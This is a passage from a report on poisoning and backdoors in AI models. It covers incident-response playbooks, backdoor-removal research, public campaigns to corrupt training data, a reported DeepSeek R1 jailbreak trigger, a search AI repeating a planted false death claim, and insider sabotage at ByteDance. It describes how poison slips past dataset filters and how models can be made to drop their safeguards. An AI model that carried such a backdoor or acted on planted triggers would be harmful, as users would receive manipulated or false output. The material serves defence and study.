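| Respond | Switch to a safe earlier version; investigate jointly with engineers, security staff and lawyers |
| Recover | Retrain if the training data was involved; test the result before full release |

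An example matrix gives an incident commander final authority to declare an incident and to take a model offline. An AI engineer carries out both decisions. The legal team advises before the model goes offline, and the communications team only needs to be told.

The matrix covers five activities, but halting a training run and blocking a dataset are not among them, so an engineer who finds poisoned data before release doesn't know who should make those decisions. An agent could also run an attacker's commands for hours while the company waits for legal advice. CoSAI expects companies to adapt the matrix. One sensible change would let the engineer on duty immediately pause a training run or switch to an older model, since both steps are easy to undo, and require the commander to confirm or reverse the decision within a few hours.

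The commander also needs a definition of "incident" that covers poisoning. OWASP, a software security non-profit, points out in its *GenAI Incident Response Guide 1.0* (July 2025) that there is no widely accepted definition of an AI incident, and that the usual definition of a cyber incident centres on threats to information systems and breaches of security policy. The Tay case fits that definition poorly, because the users who corrupted the chatbot had not broken into Microsoft's servers. OWASP counts any event in which an AI system's behaviour leads to "unintended, harmful, or risk-elevating outcomes". This lets a commander declare an incident because a model is behaving strangely, before anyone has found an intruder.

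### The poisoning playbook stops at detection

A playbook is a prepared sequence of actions for one kind of incident. CoSAI includes several samples in a standard format that software can read and partly carry out. The one for training-data poisoning has three steps:

1. A script scans the dataset for shifts in its distribution or for odd labels. In the sample settings, an item counts as anomalous if it scores above 0.85.
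2. A person reviews the scores, compares the results with known poisoning patterns such as backdoor signatures, and judges how likely poisoning is.
3. The playbook ends.

The playbook for poisoned data ends the same way whether or not the reviewer finds poison. The sample playbook for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a model's input, goes further. If the software detects an injection, responders suspend the user's session, filter the retrieved document or disable the agent, depending on how the injection arrived. They then alert the security team and log the incident. The playbook for attacks on an agent's stored memory also calls for quarantining the agent, after which staff analyse and delete the false memories.

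A team that follows CoSAI's sample poisoning playbook to the end will know that its data is probably poisoned, but the playbook has no instruction to stop training on that data. CoSAI labels it a detection playbook, and the format allows one playbook to start another, but CoSAI's own instructions say that every playbook should include containment, clean-up and a communication plan. OWASP's *Input threats* also says that organisations typically pair detection with predefined responses, partly to preserve evidence.

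The scan also suits small labelled datasets better than web text. The sample file is a single table, and pretraining documents have no labels to check. In a large corpus, 250 poisoned documents would not visibly shift the distribution. Suppose the corpus has 155 million documents, about as many as the largest models in the 250-document experiment were trained on. If the scan wrongly flags one clean document in 10,000, the reviewer gets about 15,500 false alarms and at most 250 poisoned documents. Checking them at one minute each would take more than six weeks of full-time work. The reviewer also needs known patterns to compare them with, and no public catalogue of poisoned text exists.

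A company could repair the playbook by adding a decision after the review. If the reviewer thinks poisoning is likely, the next steps would be to:

- freeze the dataset and keep a copy as evidence;
- pause every training run that uses it;
- find other data from the same source;
- list the checkpoints and released models that learned from it;
- hand the case to the incident commander.

CoSAI's general chapters cover much of the remaining work. Responders should copy the model's weights before they change anything, remove the poisoned data, and return to a secure version or retrain. They should then try to reproduce the attack to check that the fix worked, and restore the service in stages with leadership approval. A review should follow within one to two weeks of resolution, and each improvement should have an owner and a deadline. But an engineer under pressure is more likely to open the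 playbook, so the steps should be there too.

### A timeline from poisoned source to review

Suppose a company crawls a poisoned website in month 0. It pretrains a coding assistant in months 1 to 4, post-trains it in month 5 and ships it in month 6. In month 9, a customer reports that the assistant added an unexplained download command to a script.

| Phase | Evidence the company needs | What fails without it |
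|---|---|---|
| Month 0: data arrives | Address, date and hash of each page; version of the filters | Nobody can find other pages from the same source |
| Months 1–5: training | Which data each checkpoint had learned from | Nobody knows which checkpoints came before the poison |
| Month 6: release | Which customers have which version; results of earlier tests | The company can't tell who is exposed |
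| Month 9: report | Full prompt, output, model version and settings | Engineers can't reproduce the behaviour |
| Containment | Copies of weights and logs; a tested older model | The team destroys evidence or has to shut the service down |
| Clean-up | The poisoned documents and, if possible, the trigger | The next model learns the same backdoor |
| Recovery | A test that exposed the backdoor before the repair | Nobody can show that the repair worked |
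| Review | A dated record of findings and decisions | The company can't tell which control failed |

The logs from month 9 matter most, because everything after that starts from them. CoSAI recommends keeping the model's raw output, since a model may answer the same prompt differently the next time. A single failed attempt to reproduce the problem therefore proves little. The rare-string backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted worked in 1.8% of tries on average. An engineer who reruns a prompt with that success rate needs n tries for a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour again, where

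1 − (1 − 0.018)ⁿ = 0.95, so n ≈ 165

An engineer who gives up after ten tries would miss it about 83% of the time.

Once the team has a likely trigger, it can search old prompts to see who used it and which customers were affected. A company that deletes logs after 30 days can search only back to month 8, while the attacker may have been active since month 6. Keeping logs longer increases the privacy risk, since prompts to a coding assistant contain customers' code. CoSAI suggests setting the retention period when designing the system. For poisoning, that period has to account for how long a backdoor can go unnoticed, which may be much longer than for an ordinary break-in.

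Monitoring may not reveal the poisoning before the customer does. CoSAI lists poisoning among the threats that can be revealed by drift detection, which checks for changes in the overall pattern of a model's inputs and outputs. This can expose a new bias or a loss of accuracy, but if a trigger occurs in one prompt in a million, the other answers are normal and the pattern hardly changes. OWASP lists a shift in behaviour after retraining on new data as one sign of poisoning. This sign is more useful for a model that the company fine-tunes regularly than for a newly pretrained model, which has no earlier behaviour to compare.

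During the investigation, the company should also keep logs from the incident out of its training data. Many developers train models on user conversations, and the incident's logs contain the trigger next to the attacker's command. CoSAI advises companies to track which user inputs enter training sets. It also suggests using material from incidents in later training, which is reasonable if someone first replaces the malicious answer with a correct one.

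CoSAI schedules the post-incident review for one to two weeks after the incident is resolved. If the company has to pretrain again, resolution may come in month 14 or later, when the people who built the crawl in month 0 may have left. The company would do better to hold one review soon after containment and another after recovery.

Other developers may have crawled the same website, so a prompt warning from this company could help them avoid the same problem. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) reports that the industry lacks a standard way to report security failures in agents and learn from them. A coalition of more than 120 organisations has proposed one, which would require members to disclose certain agent mishaps and preserve detailed records. Any legal reporting deadlines would apply separately.

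### When there is no clean checkpoint

CoSAI's advice to roll back works well if the poison entered during fine-tuning. The company mainly needs to have kept the model from just before that stage, which never learned from the poisoned examples, and to be able to identify the poisoned batch. It can then delete those examples, repeat the fine-tuning and test the result, which costs a small fraction of what pretraining costs.

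If the poison entered during pretraining, there may be nothing to return to. Developers usually shuffle their data, so the poisoned documents are spread across the whole run. With 250 of them at random positions, the chance that a checkpoint has seen none after a fraction f of training is

(1 − f)²⁵⁰

The chance that a checkpoint is completely clean drops to one half when f, the fraction of training completed, is about 0.28%. In a 120-day run, that is about eight hours after the start. After 1% of training, or a little more than a day, the chance is 8%. A checkpoint that is likely to be completely clean is therefore practically untrained.

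A checkpoint trained on some poison might still be usable. In the 250-document experiment, 100 poisoned documents were too few to plant the backdoor at any model size. A checkpoint from 20% of the way through training would have been trained on about 50 of the 250 documents. If the company removed the remaining poison and continued from there, the backdoor might never form, and the company would save a fifth of the pretraining cost. This is only an inference from results on a gibberish backdoor, and it depends on knowing how much poison there was. If the attacker had planted 2,500 documents, the same checkpoint would have been trained on about 500.

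Some developers save selected data for the end of pretraining. If the poisoned website was part of that selection, the checkpoint from just before that stage is clean. The company can use that checkpoint only if it recorded which data went into which part of the run.

The company could temporarily bring back its previous model, if it has one. It should first check that the older training set did not include the same website, since developers often reuse data.

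### Repair without full retraining

Pretraining a model again is expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to remove a backdoor from a finished one. Many of these methods are forms of machine unlearning, which tries to make a model behave as if it had never learned from particular data. Early results were discouraging, with Pawelczyk and colleagues reporting in 2024 that unlearning failed to remove poisoning.

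One common method, gradient ascent, trains the model to do worse on the poisoned examples. Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi (2026), in *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal*, explain why this can move a backdoor instead of removing it. Consider a classifier that sorts news into four topics and labels any article containing the trigger "sports". Its loss on a poisoned example is −log p(sports), where p is the probability it gives to that label. A step that increases this loss changes the scores behind the labels as follows:

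- the score for "sports" goes down in proportion to 1 − p(sports);
- the score for every other topic k goes up in proportion to p(k).

The repair raises the score of the most likely alternative topic the most, so the model may start labelling every triggered article "business". It would then pass a test that checks only whether the trigger still produces "sports". Responders should check for any difference between the model's answers with and without the trigger.

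Chapagain and colleagues build that comparison into their method, which trains the model to give the same answer in both cases. The method requires poisoned examples with a known or reconstructed trigger. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) describes a method that edits the weights of language models and also assumes that the defender knows the trigger. The company in the timeline might have the trigger, because the customer's prompt from month 9 probably contains it, which is another reason to keep complete logs.

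#### Removing an unknown trigger

In November 2026, the Russian security site SecurityLab reported that three new methods had reduced the success of some attacks from almost 100% to between 0 and 10% (Antipov 2026, *Ваш ИИ может быть заминирован*, "Your AI may be mined"). One method confines a backdoor to a separate part of the model during training, so that the developer can switch that part off before release. This doesn't help a company that first learns of the problem in month 9. Another method removes harmful directions from fine-tuning adapters.

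The third method is for cases where nobody knows the trigger. It comes from a paper published in March, Li and Kim (2026), in *Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference*. It works in four steps:

1. The defender makes six pairs of copies of the suspect model. One copy in each pair learns a new, known backdoor, and the other trains on the same clean data without it.
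2. Subtracting the weights of one copy from the other shows what learning that backdoor changed.
3. The defender scores each small component of the network by how much it changed and how consistently it changed across the six pairs.
4. The defender resets the highest-scoring components (3% of the relevant ones in the 7-billion-parameter model) and fine-tunes the model on about 200 clean examples to restore its abilities.

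The idea is that different backdoors use many of the same mechanisms, so damaging them should also disable an unknown backdoor. Li and Kim tested this on models that already had a backdoor from fine-tuning. The table gives the attack success rate in two Llama 2 models, averaged over five kinds of attack, when the defender could edit the whole model.

| Planted behaviour | Parameters | No repair | Fine-tuning on clean data | Li and Kim |
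|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slanted sentiment | 7 billion | 28.2% | 30.0% | 2.1% |
| Slanted sentiment | 13 billion | 52.4% | 52.2% | 3.2% |
| Refusing requests | 7 billion | 82.0% | 82.7% | 6.7% |
| Refusing requests | 13 billion | 84.8% | 87.8% | 26.5% |

The method clearly beats ordinary fine-tuning on the same 200 examples, which achieved nothing, but in the hardest case about a quarter of the attacks still worked. The repair also did not fully restore the model's abilities. After one attack on the smaller model, the repaired model's average on eight general benchmarks was slightly below a clean model's. The attack had also cut the score on a mathematics test from 23.0% to 13.6%, and the repair raised it only to 17.6%.

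Using several practice backdoors can work better than using one. In one test of refusals, where the defender could edit only an adapter, a single pair of copies left an attack success rate of 40.9%, while six pairs reduced it to 10.7%. The practice backdoors may also have to resemble the real one. In the paper's illustration, both use an odd two-word phrase to trigger an insult. A company that knows nothing about its attacker can't arrange such a match.

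None of Li and Kim's backdoors came from pretraining, which is the case where a company needs repair most. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026) has some evidence on that case. The team used models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, each with eight backdoors. In one family, Gaperon, the developers had planted two of the backdoors during pretraining, and these switched the output to French or German. Bouger and colleagues trained each model to ignore one trigger and measured what happened to the other seven. The training took 20 steps, or about 84 million tokens, which is tiny compared with pretraining.

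In the 8-billion-parameter Gaperon model, removing the French backdoor also removed the German one, and removing the German one also removed the French one. Removing a backdoor the team had added later, which made the output lowercase, weakened both. In the Llama model where the team reports this comparison, training on clean text without triggers had no such effect. A defender could therefore plant a backdoor in a suspect model and then remove it, which might also remove the unknown one. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) proposes the same approach, and *Backdoor Collapse* reports that a related method cut average attack success to 4.41%.

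This did not work for every behaviour. Backdoors that made the model write one fixed sentence mostly survived the removal of other kinds, with success rates still close to 100%. All eight triggers were sequences of three unusual words, so the models may have learned to ignore triggers of that form. Bouger and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and the risk that attackers could use the findings to design backdoors that resist the treatment.

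#### Checking a repair, and repairing on suspicion

These researchers could measure success because they knew every trigger, but a company that repairs a model without knowing the trigger cannot run the same test. It could plant a few backdoors of its own before the repair and check that they disappear, but the surviving fixed-sentence backdoors show how misleading this check can be. A company that has not found the trigger should therefore restrict the agent's permissions after a repair as it would for an untested model.

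Repairing a model on suspicion alone can make a clean model less accurate. In *TARE*, Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) applied eight repair methods to image classifiers with essentially no poison in their training data. Seven reduced accuracy by between 0.13 and 5.70 percentage points, and the eighth ruined most of the models. Repair may do less harm to language models. *Plato's Form* (2026) reports that its method barely affects clean ones, because it suppresses only changes that resemble known backdoors. A company can check the effect on its own model by repairing a copy and running its usual tests, which takes little enough effort to do before anyone has confirmed the poisoning.

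### Is ordinary security response enough?

Some organisations treat AI incidents as a variant of ordinary ones. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, applies the usual phases of detection, analysis, containment, eradication and recovery to generative AI incidents. There is a good case for this, because responding to a poisoned model, like responding to a hacked server, requires an incident commander, preserved evidence and honest messages to customers, and companies already have people who can provide them. A separate AI team would also lose time working out whether strange behaviour came from a poisoned model or from an attacker with a stolen password. Even the specialised guides are largely consistent with this approach. CoSAI leaves general incident response to existing frameworks, and OWASP describes its guide as a complement to existing processes.

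Others argue that AI breaks the assumptions behind those processes. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, warns that a playbook fails when its assumptions no longer hold. CoSAI's *Defending AI Systems* (2025) presents AI agents as a challenge that traditional playbooks "simply weren't designed to handle". CoSAI's members include companies that sell security products, so they have an interest in the claim, but it is partly right for poisoning.

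Malware response relies on being able to find the malicious file, delete it, restore a clean backup and scan again. Poisoned fine-tuning fits this process quite well, with the poisoned batch as the file and the model from before fine-tuning as the backup. Poisoned pretraining does not fit, because deleting the documents does not change the model's weights, there may be no clean backup, and a final scan can miss the backdoor. The ordinary process still works for incident command, evidence handling and containment, but clean-up and recovery need people who understand how the model learned.

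A company can test its existing response process by holding a drill. CoSAI recommends discussion exercises every quarter and simulated attacks that include data poisoning. The organisers could give the response team the customer's report from month 9 and time how long the team takes to identify the poisoned source, the last clean checkpoint and the fallback model. If the team can't identify a clean checkpoint, the company should decide now whether it would pay for pretraining again, withdraw the model or keep running a repaired one with fewer permissions.

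## Poisoning on the open web: DeepSeek R1 and the public campaigns of 2026

A company may learn that its model is poisoned from a customer or from the poisoner. In 2025, a researcher announced that text placed in public code repositories had weakened the safeguards of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese language model. In 2026, two groups invited the public to help corrupt AI systems. Such announcements give responders an early warning, but they still have to find out whether any model has changed.

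### What the DeepSeek R1 case shows

Pliny the Liberator is the pseudonym of a researcher known for jailbreaks, which are prompts that make a model ignore its safeguards. Pliny publishes them on the code-sharing site GitHub, in a collection that covers more than 25 models. In early 2025, Pliny reported that a short prompt made R1 drop its usual refusals. In *Poison in the Pipeline*, Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator (2025) argue that R1 had learned from the GitHub collection during training and that the prompt worked as a trigger.

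They observed that the prompt worked. They say it did so without live internet access, and they infer that R1 must have trained on the collection. They did not find the collection in R1's training data, which DeepSeek has not published, and they don't say how often the prompt worked or whether similar prompts failed. They mention no response from DeepSeek and no attempt to get one. Both had an interest in the result, since Pliny wrote the planted text and Figueroa's employer, 0din, sells security scanning for AI systems.

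The remark about internet access matters because Pliny jailbroke another Chinese model, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-Max, at about the same time. Pliny said that model's search tool had fetched text planted online months earlier. Some observers called this training-data poisoning, but a security researcher told The Stack, a technology news site, that it was prompt injection through a retrieved page. He added that the same text could poison a model that trained on it. The planted text could therefore have affected R1 through either search or training, and the only evidence against search is what Figueroa and Pliny said.

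Even with search off, there may be explanations other than the collection. R1 could have learned about Pliny's jailbreaks from ordinary articles and posts, or its safeguards could have been weak enough for a similar prompt to work without any planted text. A fair test would keep search off and run both the original prompt and a version that doesn't refer to the planted text many times. If both worked equally often, the collection would not explain the result. If only the original worked, DeepSeek could search its training data for the collection.

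Figueroa and Pliny also point to the timing. In July 2024, a participant in an online discussion predicted that planted text would take about six months to show up in new models, and the jailbreak appeared about six months later. But the timing would fit equally well if the model had found the text through search in January 2025.

Banerjee and Aarne present the case as a successful backdoor, but they cite only Figueroa and Pliny's post. A risk register should list the case as a reported attack whose success nobody has confirmed.

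### Poison Fountain

Poison Fountain, launched in January 2026, asks website owners to feed corrupted data to the crawlers that collect training text for AI companies. Landymore (2026), in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, quotes the project as saying "we want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". Its website cites the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's view that machine intelligence threatens humanity. A project insider told The Register that nobody can stop the technology now that it has spread worldwide, so weapons are the only option left. The insider also said the members work for major US AI companies, but Landymore offers no other evidence for this.

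*Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes what looks like a much smaller operation. One developer runs the service, wrote more than half of the posts in its Reddit forum and released 11 new versions between February and June 2026. Participating website owners forward crawlers' requests to the developer's feed, which generates new text or code each time.

AI companies don't publish what their crawlers collect, so the project's full reach is unknown. Zhang and colleagues found 14 of the feed's documents in Common Crawl between January and June 2026, ten of them code and four text. They also looked there for one independent website that was serving the poison and found no record of it. Their count would miss any participating website that nobody had named on Reddit.

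#### Whether filters remove it

The usual reply to the campaign is that developers' filters will remove its data, but Reddit users are divided on this. Zhang and colleagues found threads with testable claims about such tools. In 16 of them, users expected filters to remove the output, and in 11, users said it would get through.

To test this, the team collected 2,000 responses from the feed in August 2026. Three people checked a sample of 322 and found at least one error, such as broken logic or an invented fact, in 68% of them. The team then ran the output through four public filter pipelines that developers have used to build training sets. The table shows the share of documents that passed.

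| Pipeline | Poison Fountain | Unfiltered real data | Genuine technical documentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder2 (code) | 93.6% | 95.0% | – |
| C4 (text) | 50.8% | 15.3% | 55.3% |
| FineWeb (text) | 13.0% | 8.7% | 0.3% |
| DCLM-baseline (text) | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

C4 and FineWeb passed a larger share of the poison than of the unfiltered crawl because most of the crawl is not in English. The 0.1% for DCLM-baseline is one document out of 968.

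None of the pipelines checks whether a document is correct. Most of the poisoned text that was rejected failed a rule that most words must contain a letter, and genuine technical documentation failed the same rule even more often. A developer who relaxed the rule to keep more real documentation would also let in more poison. The team also rebuilt a different tool to test page layouts, and one small formatting change raised the share of its pages that passed FineWeb's filters from 16.4% to 91.9%.

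For code, the evidence favours the campaigners, at least against public filters, though commercial developers may have better ones. The code would also have to reach a public repository, because StarCoder2's pipeline takes its files from there.

Zhang and colleagues recommend better checks, which would verify the libraries that code imports, what the program does and any factual claims. Checking libraries would probably achieve little, since only 3.0% of the feed's code had an import that could not be resolved, compared with 10.0% in a curated collection of real code. Checking what a program does would catch more, but it requires knowing what the program was supposed to do. Language models were not reliable judges. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, six models scored between 0.16 and 0.57 against the human checkers, who scored 0.92 against one another.

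#### Whether it harms a model

Poison that passes a filter may still do no damage. Zhang and colleagues did not train a model on the feed's output, and no one has published a measurement of its effect on one. The 250-document result doesn't fill this gap, because those documents all taught the same response to the same trigger, whereas Poison Fountain's errors differ from one document to the next. Scattered errors probably matter in proportion to their share of the data, and ordinary code already contains plenty of bugs. If so, 14 documents would make no noticeable difference.

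A better reply to the campaigners is therefore that there is too little of this poison, with errors too varied, to do much harm. This reply depends on dilution. In Fortune (2025), Vasilios Mavroudis, who worked on the 250-document experiment, warned defenders against relying on dilution. His warning applies to Poison Fountain only if the developer starts to plant one consistent behaviour, which the developer could do by updating the feed, without any action by the participating websites.

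If the campaign grew large enough to cause damage, small developers who rely on public filters would probably suffer first, even though the campaign opposes advanced AI as a threat to humanity.

### The rabies story

The Reddit group r/poisonai, called r/poison in some reports, gained 46,000 followers between January and August 2026, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026). Its members post absurd falsehoods, such as a claim that US regulators class vanilla soy lattes as three-bean soup. Their aim, according to Tom's Guide's *DuckDuckGo's AI falsely claimed Donald Trump died of rabies*, is to show how readily AI models present false data as fact. Schurter (2026) gives a similar reason in *Suchmaschinen-KI behauptet, Trump sei an Tollwut gestorben* ("Search-engine AI claims Trump died of rabies"). None of these reports names an organiser.

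In June 2026, members posted that Donald Trump had died of rabies on 7 June after Vice President JD Vance bit him. Search Assist, DuckDuckGo's AI search summary, then told users that Trump was dead. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644* (2026) records that the answer cited an article on a site called WKNA49 and an unrelated ABC News report. DuckDuckGo said people had "deliberately tricked" Search Assist. It corrected the answer and planned further updates.

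The false claim almost certainly came from search. The answer cited web pages, and the database dates the incident to 25 June, 18 days after the supposed death, which leaves very little time to crawl the web, train a model and release it. The OECD's *DuckDuckGo AI Spreads False Trump Death Story After Reddit Data Poisoning* (2026), an entry in its AI incidents monitor, attributes the claim to "poisoned training or input data" without specifying which. There is no evidence that the group has changed a trained model, but it achieved its stated aim, since an AI product repeated an obvious joke as fact and cited sources for it.

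Reddit told AdNews that it had taken no action against the group because the content "is clearly satire". That is a reasonable description for people who read the posts on Reddit, where the group's name and other posts make the satire obvious. But Search Assist cited the version on WKNA49, which lacked that context.

### Commercial poisoning

OECD's *AI Data Poisoning Threatens National Security and Public Safety in China* describes a covert trade in China, reported in April 2026, in which people insert false data and backdoors into large AI models. It lists misleading product recommendations and political manipulation among the effects. The entry is an AI-generated summary that names no company or model and gives no figures. It justifies looking for such a trade, but it does not establish how large the trade is or whether any backdoor worked.

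The evidence from outside China is more specific. *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* (Koebler, 2026) reports that companies selling peptides spammed r/biohackers, a forum about experimenting with one's own health, to influence chatbots' answers. The OECD's *AI-Driven Spam Campaigns Manipulate Reddit to Influence Chatbot Outputs* (2026) adds that marketing agencies take part and that some of the posts are fake.

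Marketers call this kind of work AI engine optimisation. Robbie Ford, a media researcher at Monash University, told AdNews that whether it counts as poisoning or as a brand campaign depends on one's perspective. For a response team, deception is a more useful test. A company that invents satisfied customers is planting false data, while one that praises its product under its own name is advertising, even if a model learns from the advertisement.

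These companies probably gain more from influencing search than training. A search result can change within days, and in Graf and colleagues' experiments, post-training removed most of a planted brand preference from the larger models. However, fake posts written for search may stay online and enter a later training set. Graf and colleagues also found that the text of automatically placed web advertisements does not appear in the plain text that crawlers extract, so a company trying to reach training data would have to plant posts or comments instead of buying such advertisements.

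### How a response team would handle each case

OWASP defines an AI incident by how a system behaves, so the DuckDuckGo case counts as one. Poison Fountain does not, because nobody has shown that it changed any system's behaviour.

| Case | Is it an incident? | Who owns it? | What can they contain? | Whom should they tell? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | Yes, if the prompt works as reported, whatever the cause | DeepSeek, and anyone who runs a downloaded copy | The prompt, on services they run; the GitHub collection, in future training data | Companies that use R1; other developers who train on GitHub |
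| Poison Fountain | Not yet; it is a known threat | Each developer's head of training data | Known addresses, before a crawl; stored pages, if the crawl logs are good enough | Dataset maintainers and other developers |
| r/poisonai | Yes, for DuckDuckGo | DuckDuckGo | The false answer and the pages behind it | Users who saw the answer; other AI search services |
| Chinese data trade | The OECD says yes, but responders can't investigate without a named model | Nobody, until someone identifies a model | Nothing yet | The model's developer, once known |

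DeepSeek could block the prompt on its own service the same day, without first settling the argument about training. Other people have downloaded copies of R1 that DeepSeek does not control, so telling the companies that run them matters more.

Poison Fountain is easy to neglect because it has caused no incident. A company should still make someone responsible for the risk, who can open an investigation if the company finds the feed's output in its data.

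### What monitoring can and cannot catch

Public campaigns have to tell potential supporters where to find their tools, and developers can read the same announcements. Zhang and colleagues collected 173 possible addresses, mostly from Reddit, and had eight left after removing news links and other irrelevant results. Common Crawl had stored generated pages from three of the eight: the Poison Fountain feed and two "tarpits", which trap crawlers in endless generated pages. These three accounted for 704 captures in six months, all of which a crawler could have avoided by blocking their addresses.

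Checking the archive afterwards is also worthwhile. One page from Nepenthes, a tarpit, got into FineWeb, a widely used training set. The team found it by searching more than 443 million documents, and could match it to its entry in Common Crawl because they knew its address and capture time. A developer who keeps records of addresses and capture times could find and delete the page before training.

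But monitoring Reddit missed most of the material. Common Crawl had also stored 4,353 documents, 88.5% of all the captured output, from two websites run by the developer of another tarpit, Iocaine. No post in the study had disclosed either address. These documents probably did little harm, because the filters removed at least 96% of Iocaine's text in tests, but a more capable attacker could stay off Reddit too.

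Blocking the Poison Fountain feed also does not block the websites that pass its output on. The crawler receives the poison from the participating website's own address, while ordinary visitors see the normal pages, so a person checking the site would probably notice nothing. Developers also cannot share a list of hashes, as LAION did for illegal images, because the feed generates a new document for every request (all 14 captures were different).

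Copies cause a similar problem for search. If DuckDuckGo had blocked r/poisonai in advance, Search Assist could still have cited WKNA49. Blocking all of Reddit would not have kept the copy out either, and it would be excessive because developers value the site's ordinary conversations.

Respecting website owners' requests not to be crawled may prevent some poisoning. Zhang and colleagues note that more than a million customers of Cloudflare, an internet services company, had chosen to block AI crawlers by July 2025. Some owners who serve poison probably just want crawlers to stay away, and a crawler that obeys their requests never receives the poison. This would not satisfy Poison Fountain's developer, who wants to damage AI systems, but it might reduce the number of websites that take part in the project.

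Covert sellers don't publish addresses or requests, so developers have to look for the planted posts themselves. A sudden run of similar praise for one product from new accounts is suspicious, and Reddit can spot it more easily than an AI company because it holds the account records. Reddit told AdNews that its recent improvements had caught about 25,000 fake posts and comments. A developer that trains on Reddit's data could ask for a list of the posts that Reddit later removed and delete them from its own copy.

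Developers could also share what they find. Banerjee and Aarne propose a centre, set up through the US Department of Homeland Security, where leading AI developers and national security agencies would exchange information about threats. The centre would be more useful against web poisoning if it included Common Crawl, since blocking a malicious address there would protect every training set built from later crawls.

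## When fixes do not hold: insider changes at ByteDance and xAI

A developer can block malicious websites, but those filters don't stop an employee who can change the training system. In 2024, an intern at ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, interfered with model training. In 2025, someone at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, twice changed the instructions of its chatbot Grok without authorisation. xAI then promised safeguards, but Grok failed again within eight weeks.

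### What ByteDance confirmed and denied

On 19 October 2024, after rumours had spread on the messaging service WeChat, ByteDance publicly confirmed that an intern on its commercial technology team had "maliciously interfered" with the training of a research model, and that it had dismissed him in August. According to the BBC's *TikTok owner sacks intern for sabotaging AI project*, the company said the interference had not affected its commercial operations or its large language models.

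The rumours put the damage at more than 8,000 graphics processors and tens of millions of dollars. ByteDance called these claims "seriously exaggerated" but gave no figure of its own. The headline of *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’* (Rogelberg, 2024) nevertheless presents a $10 million loss as fact. ByteDance sued the intern that November for 8 million yuan, or about $1.1 million. According to TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024), legal experts thought this roughly matched the direct losses, such as wasted computing power.

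Chinese media often call the case "poisoning", a word the intern rejects. The published accounts mainly describe tampering with code and shared models, and nobody has reported an attempt to plant hidden behaviour. The case was sabotage of training by an insider, which a data filter can't prevent.

### How colleagues found the interference

Early reports said little about the discovery. *Doctoral intern dismissed for disrupting ByteDance AI training* (Wu, 2024) cites a Chinese report that an internal machine-learning team could not work out why training had become unstable. A fuller account appeared in October 2026, when the intern gave his version on a podcast and former colleagues published a long statement in reply.

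The colleagues say they found the cause by luck. On 30 July 2024, someone investigating a failed training job noticed altered code on one machine. The login records showed that only the machine's owner and the intern had used it. The next day, a colleague found more suspicious code in the intern's personal folder.

The parties still disagree about how long the interference lasted and whom it affected.

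| Account | Duration | What it affected |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance's internal notice | June and July 2024 | A research project's training jobs |
| Former colleagues | March to July 2024 | Two projects, one after the other |
| The intern | About ten days, with about five interventions | One other intern's programs |

The colleagues' statement is the most detailed account, but it comes from one side of a dispute. 凤凰网's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026) ("Dismissed ByteDance intern's start-up valued at $200 million; the two sides disagree about the poisoning") checked the identities of three people who vouched for the statement. Two were joint first authors of the video-generation project that they say the intern sabotaged. These checks make the statement more credible but do not confirm each allegation in it.

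If the statement is accurate, the search took a lot of staff time. Huxiu's *田柯宇发誓，说谎会“终生研究受挫”* (2026), a critical commentary on the intern, summarises the colleagues' claim that staff in Beijing, Shanghai and Seattle worked round-the-clock shifts during the worst months. They also say that the intern attended the troubleshooting meetings and adjusted his code to whatever the team was checking, and that some of them began to doubt their own technical judgement.

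Login records pointed to a suspect almost at once, but only after somebody knew which machine to examine. Routinely comparing every machine's software with an approved copy could have found the alteration much earlier, without anyone having to suspect a colleague. The comparison would have to run from a system that the research team could not edit. Someone outside the team should also investigate when failures stay unexplained for more than a few days, since an insider may be attending the team's meetings.

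The sabotage made training fail, so dozens of people had a reason to look for a cause. A backdoor would have been harder to find, because an insider who planted one would want training to go smoothly.

### Dismissal, a lawsuit and no announced control

ByteDance reported the intern to his university and to two Chinese anti-fraud alliances. The intern repeatedly denied the accusation, blamed another intern and complained to the police that he had been defamed, according to a company insider who spoke to Xu (2024, *Ex-Intern Sued by ByteDance for USD1.1 Million Wins Global AI Paper Award*). ByteDance then sued him in Beijing's Haidian District court for damages, 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology.

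The court ordered the intern to pay 500,000 yuan for breach of contract, a sixteenth of the damages ByteDance had sought, and rejected the company's request for an apology. ByteDance's appeal was still pending in October 2026. According to 凤凰网's *被字节辞退实习生AI创业融资近3000万美元，叫板“AI教母”？* (2026) ("Dismissed ByteDance intern raises nearly $30 million for AI start-up, challenging the 'godmother of AI'?"), Bloomberg saw the ruling and reported that he also forfeited his wages. The intern says the 500,000 yuan equals his wages plus the company's legal costs, so the two penalties may overlap.

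He now admits that he stopped another intern's programs and that this was wrong. He calls it a "vigilante act" against someone who had been shutting down colleagues' work, and says he never touched anyone else's experiments.

ByteDance announced only punitive measures. TechNode reports that the company presented the lawsuit as proof of "zero tolerance" for internal security breaches, and the press coverage mentions no change to access rights, code review or logging. An industry insider quoted in Yicai's *[Fact Check] TikTok Owner ByteDance Confirms Intern Sabotaged AI Model Training* said the missing control was permission isolation, which limits each person to the systems their own work requires. The insider also recommended real-time monitoring for abuse of permissions, but warned that it takes considerable money and coordination between departments.

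ByteDance may well have made such changes privately, and no one has reported a second case there. But punishment alone is a weak control because it deters only people who expect to get caught, and the colleagues say they caught this intern by chance. It is also unclear whether the punishment will harm him in the long term, since investors put nearly $30 million into his start-up in 2026.

### Grok's instructions, February to July 2025

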